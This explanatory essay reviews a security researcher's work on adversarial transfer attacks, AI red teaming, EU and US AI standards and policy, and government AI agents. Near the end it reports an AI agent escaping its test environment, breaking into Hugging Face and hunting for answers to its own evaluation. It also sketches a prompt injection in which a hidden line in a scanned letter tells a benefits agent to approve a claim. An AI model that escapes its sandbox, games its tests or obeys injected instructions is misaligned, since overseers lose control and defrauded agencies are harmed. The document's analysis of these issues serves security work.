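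The main support for using similarity comes from an earlier study by Klause and Bunzel, which had mixed results. They found no type of attack for which similarity and transfer were consistently related across all the networks. SqueezeNet, a small network, was most similar to MNASNet, yet attacks between them had some of SqueezeNet's lowest transfer rates. The target's size seemed to matter more. Attacks from other networks succeeded 87% of the time on the largest RegNet model and 68% on SqueezeNet.

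The best result came from a decision tree, a model that predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. It predicted the transfer rate to within one percentage point 96% of the time for one class of targeted black-box attacks, but only 8% of the time for all targeted attacks together. Its overall error was slightly larger than if it had always guessed the average.

Even the good result may depend little on similarity. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, which nearly identifies the network, and the same networks could appear in both the training and the test data, so the tree may just have learned which networks are easy to fool. Cox told GlobalDots that Bunzel's work on similarity was a major breakthrough, but the study says more research is needed before anyone generalises from it.

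CKA also has a practical limit, because it requires the responses of a trained network. Cox and Bunzel want companies to be able to estimate risk before training a model, so they hope to develop measures based on a network's design instead. For now, CKA suits a defender who already has a trained model and can look inside it.

Other research from 2025 suggests that the danger of transfer varies more than Cox's statements imply. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that most earlier studies had trained the surrogate and the target on overlapping data, often with the same list of categories. A real attacker might have neither. The researchers collected about two million images from the web to train independent surrogates. In one set of tests, attacks designed on simple surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy by 11% to 21%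 on average. This supports Cox's claim that an attacker can succeed without the target's data, but it also shows that the attack may be less effective.

*TransferBench*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports a similar problem. It compared attacks built on groups of surrogates in 17 settings and found that existing methods failed to generalise to the harder ones. Earlier evaluations had neglected the choice of surrogates, among other things. This is a good argument for Cox and Bunzel's aim of choosing surrogates deliberately, though not for CKA in particular.

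### Cox's case against AI red teaming

Cox uses the paper to criticize the way companies test language models. She told GlobalDots that testers "spray a bunch of prompts" at a model, block the ones that work and call the result security. The number of possible attacks is effectively infinite, so blocking a few thousand leaves many more. She adds that published collections of successful prompts give criminals a starting point.

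Cox contrasts testing a model with traditional penetration testing, which she says can find nearly all the relevant attacks. This overstates what penetration testing can do, since testers miss flaws in ordinary software too. But the contrast is partly right, because a developer can often fix a faulty line of code completely, while blocking one prompt may leave thousands of close variants that still work.

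Cox instead teaches developers to use a threat model to choose what to test, then to monitor the system against set thresholds. *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* (Cox, 2026) adds a third step, stress testing the monitoring itself.

An attack can be too small to trigger the alarm, as with the 250 poisoned documents. One seller with one altered photo will barely change the share of listings that shoppers report as dangerous, so his knife may reach a buyer before anyone notices.

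In May 2026, Cox offered her surrogate test as a free replacement for AI red teaming. In *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, Cox (2026) calls it faster, cheaper and "mathematically defensible", and says it can map the adversarial subspaces of "any AI system, anywhere". This contradicts the paper, which used similarity because mapping was likely infeasible. She was more careful in the GlobalDots interview, where she said the method lets researchers "start to map the boundaries" and called the problem challenging.

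Only the paper's version is sound. A company can learn from four transfer rates how often certain attacks work, but not the shape of a high-dimensional region. Extending the method to "any AI system" also goes beyond the evidence, because all the CKA figures come from image networks and the products Cox criticises mostly test language models.

### The NIST proof

In her June 2026 newsletter, Cox presents a mathematical proof as confirmation of her work. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that in any given system of proof, some true statements cannot be proved. Guardrails are the measures that stop an AI system from giving out forbidden information or behaving badly, and Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no set of them can withstand every adversarial prompt.

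This strongly supports Cox's view that blocking prompts can never be complete. It does not prove her surrogate test, because it concerns guardrails and not transfer between models. A proof that a successful prompt exists also doesn't show how long an attacker will take to find it, and a guardrail that holds for a month against a skilled attacker is still useful.

Cox also concludes that continuous monitoring is the only way forward. But Vassilev counts safety classifiers and confidence thresholds among the guardrails, so a monitor built from them will miss some attacks too. The better argument for monitoring is that it can limit the damage after other defences fail.

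### Objections and replies

Cox says that AI red teamers mocked her and demanded proof of the 25-dimensional subspace. She doesn't name them, so their objections are known only through her account. She replied that the figure came from the 2017 paper, reprinted the paper's description of the method and noted that nearly 600 works have cited it. Her reply gives the source of the number but doesn't show that it applies to modern language models, which the 2017 study did not test. Cox attributes the industry's neglect of her solution to sexism and says that, in her opinion, the neglect amounts to fraud.

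In one outside response, the blog post *Beyond Mapping Adversarial Subspaces*, Truong welcomes the surrogate test but considers it insufficient. Truong argues that a system that learns from its users may absorb hostile inputs and become more vulnerable after the test. The post offers no experiment and also promotes Truong's security products, but the basic point is reasonable. If the marketplace retrains its image model every night, the transfer rates measured last month may no longer hold.

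The more serious objection to Cox is that incomplete testing can still be valuable. A tester who finds a prompt that makes the refund agent pay out has found a real flaw, even if others remain. But testing can't show that there are no more. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts all fail to break a system, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts would succeed. At a million prompts a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 successes, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

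Testing a model by typing prompts is also less naive than Cox suggests. Microsoft's red team, which began by attacking older kinds of models, drew eight lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. One lesson, as Willison reported from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, was that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Against language models, plain prompts had turned out to matter more than mathematical attacks. A company that replaced its prompt tests with surrogate tests could miss the attacks it is most likely to face.

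Many people share Cox's complaint about the industry. The hacker conference DEF CON warned in a report in early 2025 that red teaming alone cannot protect AI systems, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. Schulhoff is just as harsh in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, although he runs a large AI red teaming platform. His first contest collected over 600,000 attacks.

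Most researchers who criticise AI red teaming want to improve it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree with Cox that the term once meant something broader and that testers now focus too narrowly on models. They would extend red teaming to seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and have the team ask at the start whether the problem needs AI. They also call for monitoring after release. Their proposal is close to Cox's programme, but they call it red teaming, a name she rejects. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, defend the name, describing AI red teaming as a specialised form of the older security practice.

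*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives Cox's insistence on threat models a firmer basis. It examines attack success rates, the percentages testers often use to compare systems. Such a rate means little until testers define what counts as success, which attacks they are sampling and how many tries the attacker gets. If a prompt works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so two companies could report 5% and 92% for equally vulnerable systems.

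In Cox and Bunzel's test, too, the marketplace's rates of 80% and 40% are comparable only if the testers altered the photos by the same amount, used the same kinds of attack and counted success in the same way. Cox and Bunzel warn that results can change with the size of the alteration, but their method doesn't specify which size to use.

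## Standards, regulation and government use of AI

A standard can set in advance how companies test their models, which makes the results easier to compare. According to her biographies, Cox contributes to work on such standards through the Exchange. She also comments on American AI policy in her newsletter.

### How the guide reaches formal standards

OWASP says the Exchange has a "unique partnership with formal standards". Its listed collaborators include ISO/IEC, which writes international standards, and CEN-CENELEC, which writes European ones.

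The guide's text can enter a standard through a drafting committee, which can copy passages without asking permission, or through contributors' comments on the committee's drafts. OWASP credits one contributor with past work as a liaison to several institutes, and 17 with reviewing the EU's AI security standard in summer 2026. The reviewers include people at OpenAI, UBS and BNP Paribas, companies that may have to meet the EU's requirements.

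OWASP says the Exchange shaped two standards in particular. One is ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to security threats against AI systems. It covers how to understand, detect and mitigate threats such as data poisoning and model theft, according to the abstract reproduced in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists a final draft from June, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the first edition on 14 October.

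The other is prEN 18282, the draft European security standard for the EU AI Act. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes its definition of a data poisoning attack from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, with small changes. Wording that the Exchange gets into the ISO standard can therefore end up in the European one too.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

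The article's fifth paragraph says that a high-risk system must resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The Act doesn't say how much security is "appropriate". For that, companies can look to a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A firm that sells recruitment software may use its own method instead, but it must show that the method satisfies Article 15.

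prEN 18282 does not yet have this effect. According to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026. A formal vote comes next, but CEN lists no date for it. Even after a successful vote, the European Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the Act's deadlines. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, before the rules for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards before they had to meet the requirements. The committee has gained 16 months, but if the vote slips to late 2027, companies will have little time to adopt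 the result.

### What Cox contributed

OWASP's claim to have shaped the standards is plausible. CEN-CENELEC credits a working group on AI cybersecurity in the foreword to its draft and doesn't mention OWASP, but this proves little because forewords seldom name everyone who supplied text. The overlap between the threats in the draft and the Exchange is weak evidence for the claim, since Article 15 lists most of the same threats. A comparison of the wording, or the committee's record of comments, would be better evidence.

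The claims about Cox herself are harder to check because her biographies from SANS and Infosecurity Magazine don't name a standard, a clause or a date. SANS describes her as AI Policy Lead at the Exchange and a contributor to "international standards including EU AI Act technical requirements". Infosecurity Magazine says she contributes to "technical advisory" for engineering standards and to requirements for the AI Act. Both descriptions probably refer to the technical standard, because EU lawmakers wrote the legal requirements.

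OWASP does not credit Cox with the summer 2026 review. She could still have contributed to the draft before that review, since her credit line ends with "much more". Her clearest credit is for federated learning, which OWASP says no ISO/IEC standard yet covers as a security control. If that is still true now that ISO/IEC 27090 is out, the best documented part of her work on the guide is not in the ISO standards.

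### What a legal threshold could mean

Cox and Bunzel argue that companies need to measure their risk from adversarial attacks as well as defend against them. In November 2025, they wrote that regulatory compliance now requires companies to quantify this risk, while regulators are still working out where to set thresholds.

They made the first point before the high-risk rules had taken effect. But Article 9 of the Act does require providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify numerical thresholds, so providers have to choose and defend their own.

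Cox and Bunzel also argue that testers cannot cover every attack. A law can't sensibly require a model to resist 99% of all possible attacks, because nobody can list them or say how often each will occur. It could instead require the model to resist 99% of the attacks in a specified test.

The European draft takes this second approach. CEN-CENELEC says in the introduction that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Its clauses on testing cover how to identify the relevant attacks, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and which criteria a system must meet to pass.

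The choice of surrogates can decide whether a model passes the test. The marketplace's image model had transfer rates of 80%, 75%, 45% and 40% on its four surrogates. The Act probably wouldn't treat that model as high-risk, but the same arithmetic would apply to a model that it did. Suppose the rule caps the average transfer rate at 55%. With all four surrogates, the average is 60% and the model fails. If the company leaves out the first surrogate, the average falls to about 53% and the model passes. Both sets of surrogates meet Cox and Bunzel's minimum requirements.

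A usable standard would have to specify how testers choose surrogate models, how much they may alter an input, and whether the average or the worst result counts. But developers can train a model to pass a test they know in advance, so regulators could keep some of the attacks secret and change them every year.

Thresholds can also apply to what happens after an attack succeeds. The draft has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control for each of the five problems in Article 15. A credit-scoring company could limit how many hours a poisoned model stays in use before someone notices, and how long the team takes to restore the last clean version. These limits fit Cox's emphasis on monitoring, and a company can practise meeting them without listing every attack.

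If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets providers use another measure, provided they justify it in their technical documentation. This is sensible in a young field, but it means the standard's strictness depends on how strictly reviewers judge those justifications.

### The AI Action Plan

Cox's writing on US AI policy is more about who benefits from it than about technical standards. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the plan as a 23-page document about "winning the AI race". The law firm Davis Polk (2025) counts over 100 federal policy actions in it, about 30 of them on infrastructure such as data centres and power.

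Cox responded with a two-part series. In the public summary of the first part, she says Silicon Valley has pushed anti-China policy for more than 25 years, and that readers need to know who the "power players" are. Other researchers share part of this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to promote military partnerships and lighter regulation.

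In the second part, Cox writes that while Americans argue about "woke" AI, a "literal power-grab" is under way in the rural South, where the investor Peter Thiel "and friends" are backing power plants. Backing a power plant is an ordinary investment, so whether this is a power grab depends on who gets the electricity and who pays for it.

The plan's supporters can reply that a policy may be good even if its backers profit from it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the plan in *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) for removing regulatory barriers and speeding up construction, and calls it "a giant leap in the right direction". In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the blogger Zvi found the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". Security was also among the plan's aims. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for federal experts to check foreign AI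 systems for backdoors, and for the military and intelligence agencies to publish standards for their own use of AI.

Since then, data centres have become a much bigger political issue. Brookings reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. Cox was right early on that infrastructure deserved more attention, though local opposition does not show that investors did anything improper.

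In a later post about an executive order by Trump, Cox argues that "a push for deregulation is a push towards warfare applications". Events have only partly supported this, because oversight has grown alongside military use. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution, after a period in which companies faced fairly few restrictions.

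### California's chatbot law

Cox published "California Wants You To Know Your AI Chatbot Doesn't Love You" on 1 October 2025. She wrote that lawmakers were responding to "AI-enabled tragedies" by "regulating the impossible" while keeping big technology companies on their side. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the bill that fits her description, on 13 October, according to KnowTechie.

California's companion chatbot law covers chatbots that simulate a human relationship. Levi, McTigue and Slawe (2025), in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, say operators' main duties are to tell users they are talking to a chatbot, follow a protocol to prevent certain harmful content, and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

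Cox's word "impossible" fits the duty to detect suicidal thoughts better than the other duties. Any operator can display a notice that the user is talking to a machine, but no filter can catch every dangerous message. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that operators must use "evidence-based methods" for this detection, although the law does not define the term. A developer whose filter catches 90% of dangerous messages can't tell from the law whether that is enough.

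The best reply to Cox is that the law requires a protocol but not perfect results. Its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to protect children from social isolation, according to Gizmodo's *California Wants AI Chatbots to Remind Users They Aren't People*. A reminder that a chatbot isn't a person may help with that even if the filter sometimes fails. The law isn't especially lenient toward technology companies either. Individuals can sue for $1,000 per violation plus legal costs, according to the National Law Review, so 5,000 successful claims for one violation each would cost an operator at least $5 million.

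The annual reports begin on 1 July 2027. They may show how often operators encounter users in crisis, but the state will also need to know how many crises the filters missed.

### AI agents in place of federal workers

In a post of 15 July 2025, Cox asks what could go wrong if AI agents replaced the federal workers who had recently lost their jobs, and what the threat model would be. According to WIRED's *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents*, the entrepreneur Anthony Jancso was hiring for a project to have AI do the work of tens of thousands of federal employees. He had earlier recruited for DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. Some former employees of the data company Palantir replied with clown emojis when he advertised the project to them.

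Suppose a benefits office replaces its clerks with an agent that reads claims and issues payments. An applicant could hide a line in a scanned letter telling the agent to approve the claim. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in data the system will later read. A clerk would probably ignore the line, but an agent may obey it, and attackers can copy a successful letter for thousands of claims. Cox argues that, for agents generally, the amount of damage depends on the system's architecture. If a person must approve payments above $500, for example, the attacker can't steal a large sum in one payment.

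The cuts also removed people who might have caught such mistakes. Fortune (2025) reported that DOGE had closed 18F, a government technology unit with 90 to 100 researchers, designers and product managers, while its parent agency was preparing its own chatbot.

The strongest case for AI agents in government is that they can take over paperwork and leave decisions to people. FedScoop's *How AI agents can future-proof the federal workforce* makes this case and presents agents as a way to keep good civil servants. This argument addresses the general worry about AI in government better than it addresses Cox's criticism of using AI to replace people.

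In the year after her post, the federal government lost staff and expanded its use of AI, but that doesn't mean AI agents took over the vacant jobs. Nextgov's *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers* (2026) reports over 270,000 departures and says the government licensed ChatGPT to all federal agencies in August 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but remained concentrated in a few large agencies.

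### Whether government AI can be secured

Cox discussed government AI again on 14 May 2026 in *Securing AI*, an episode of the legal podcast National Security Law Today. The host introduced her as chief executive and head of research at Bermuda Hundred Strategies, which is probably the unlaunched company mentioned in her SANS biography. The show's reading list credits her with an *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, although she dislikes the term "red teaming".

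The episode is about whether AI tools in national security can "actually be secured". According to the show's notes, Cox and the host discussed how threat modeling can help, why prompt injection is a serious risk as agencies adopt more AI, and whether a model can be corrected after harmful inputs.

How to remove an input's effects depends on where the input went. If it stayed in one conversation, ending the conversation removes it. If an agent saved it to memory, someone has to find and delete the note. If developers trained the model on it, deleting the document no longer helps, because training has already changed the model's parameters. They then have to restore an earlier version or retrain the model.

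Cox's published work implies that government AI can be made safer but never completely secure. An agency should therefore decide which failures it can tolerate before it connects a model to anything important. It can tolerate an error caused by a bad prompt in a system that summarises public reports, but the same kind of error in a system that selects military targets may be irreversible.

The Trump administration issued two directives within weeks of the episode. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the national security memorandum followed that week. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and treats AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that agencies must assure that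 the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". This requirement raises the same problem as Article 15, because an agency can test a system at length and still miss the input that makes it fail.

That summer, OpenAI developers asked an AI agent to find software flaws in a test environment. The agent escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where it looked for answers to its own evaluation. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials and security experts warn that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could expose government networks to similar breaches.

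Cox's boolean path starts with a deliberate adversary, but nobody had told the agent to attack Hugging Face. The path's four conditions still help, because the agent needed a way out of its test environment and its developers could have closed that route. A team that considers only criminals and foreign spies as attackers, however, would overlook its own agent. The Exchange's contributors have since added the incident as an example in the guide's advice on isolating agents.
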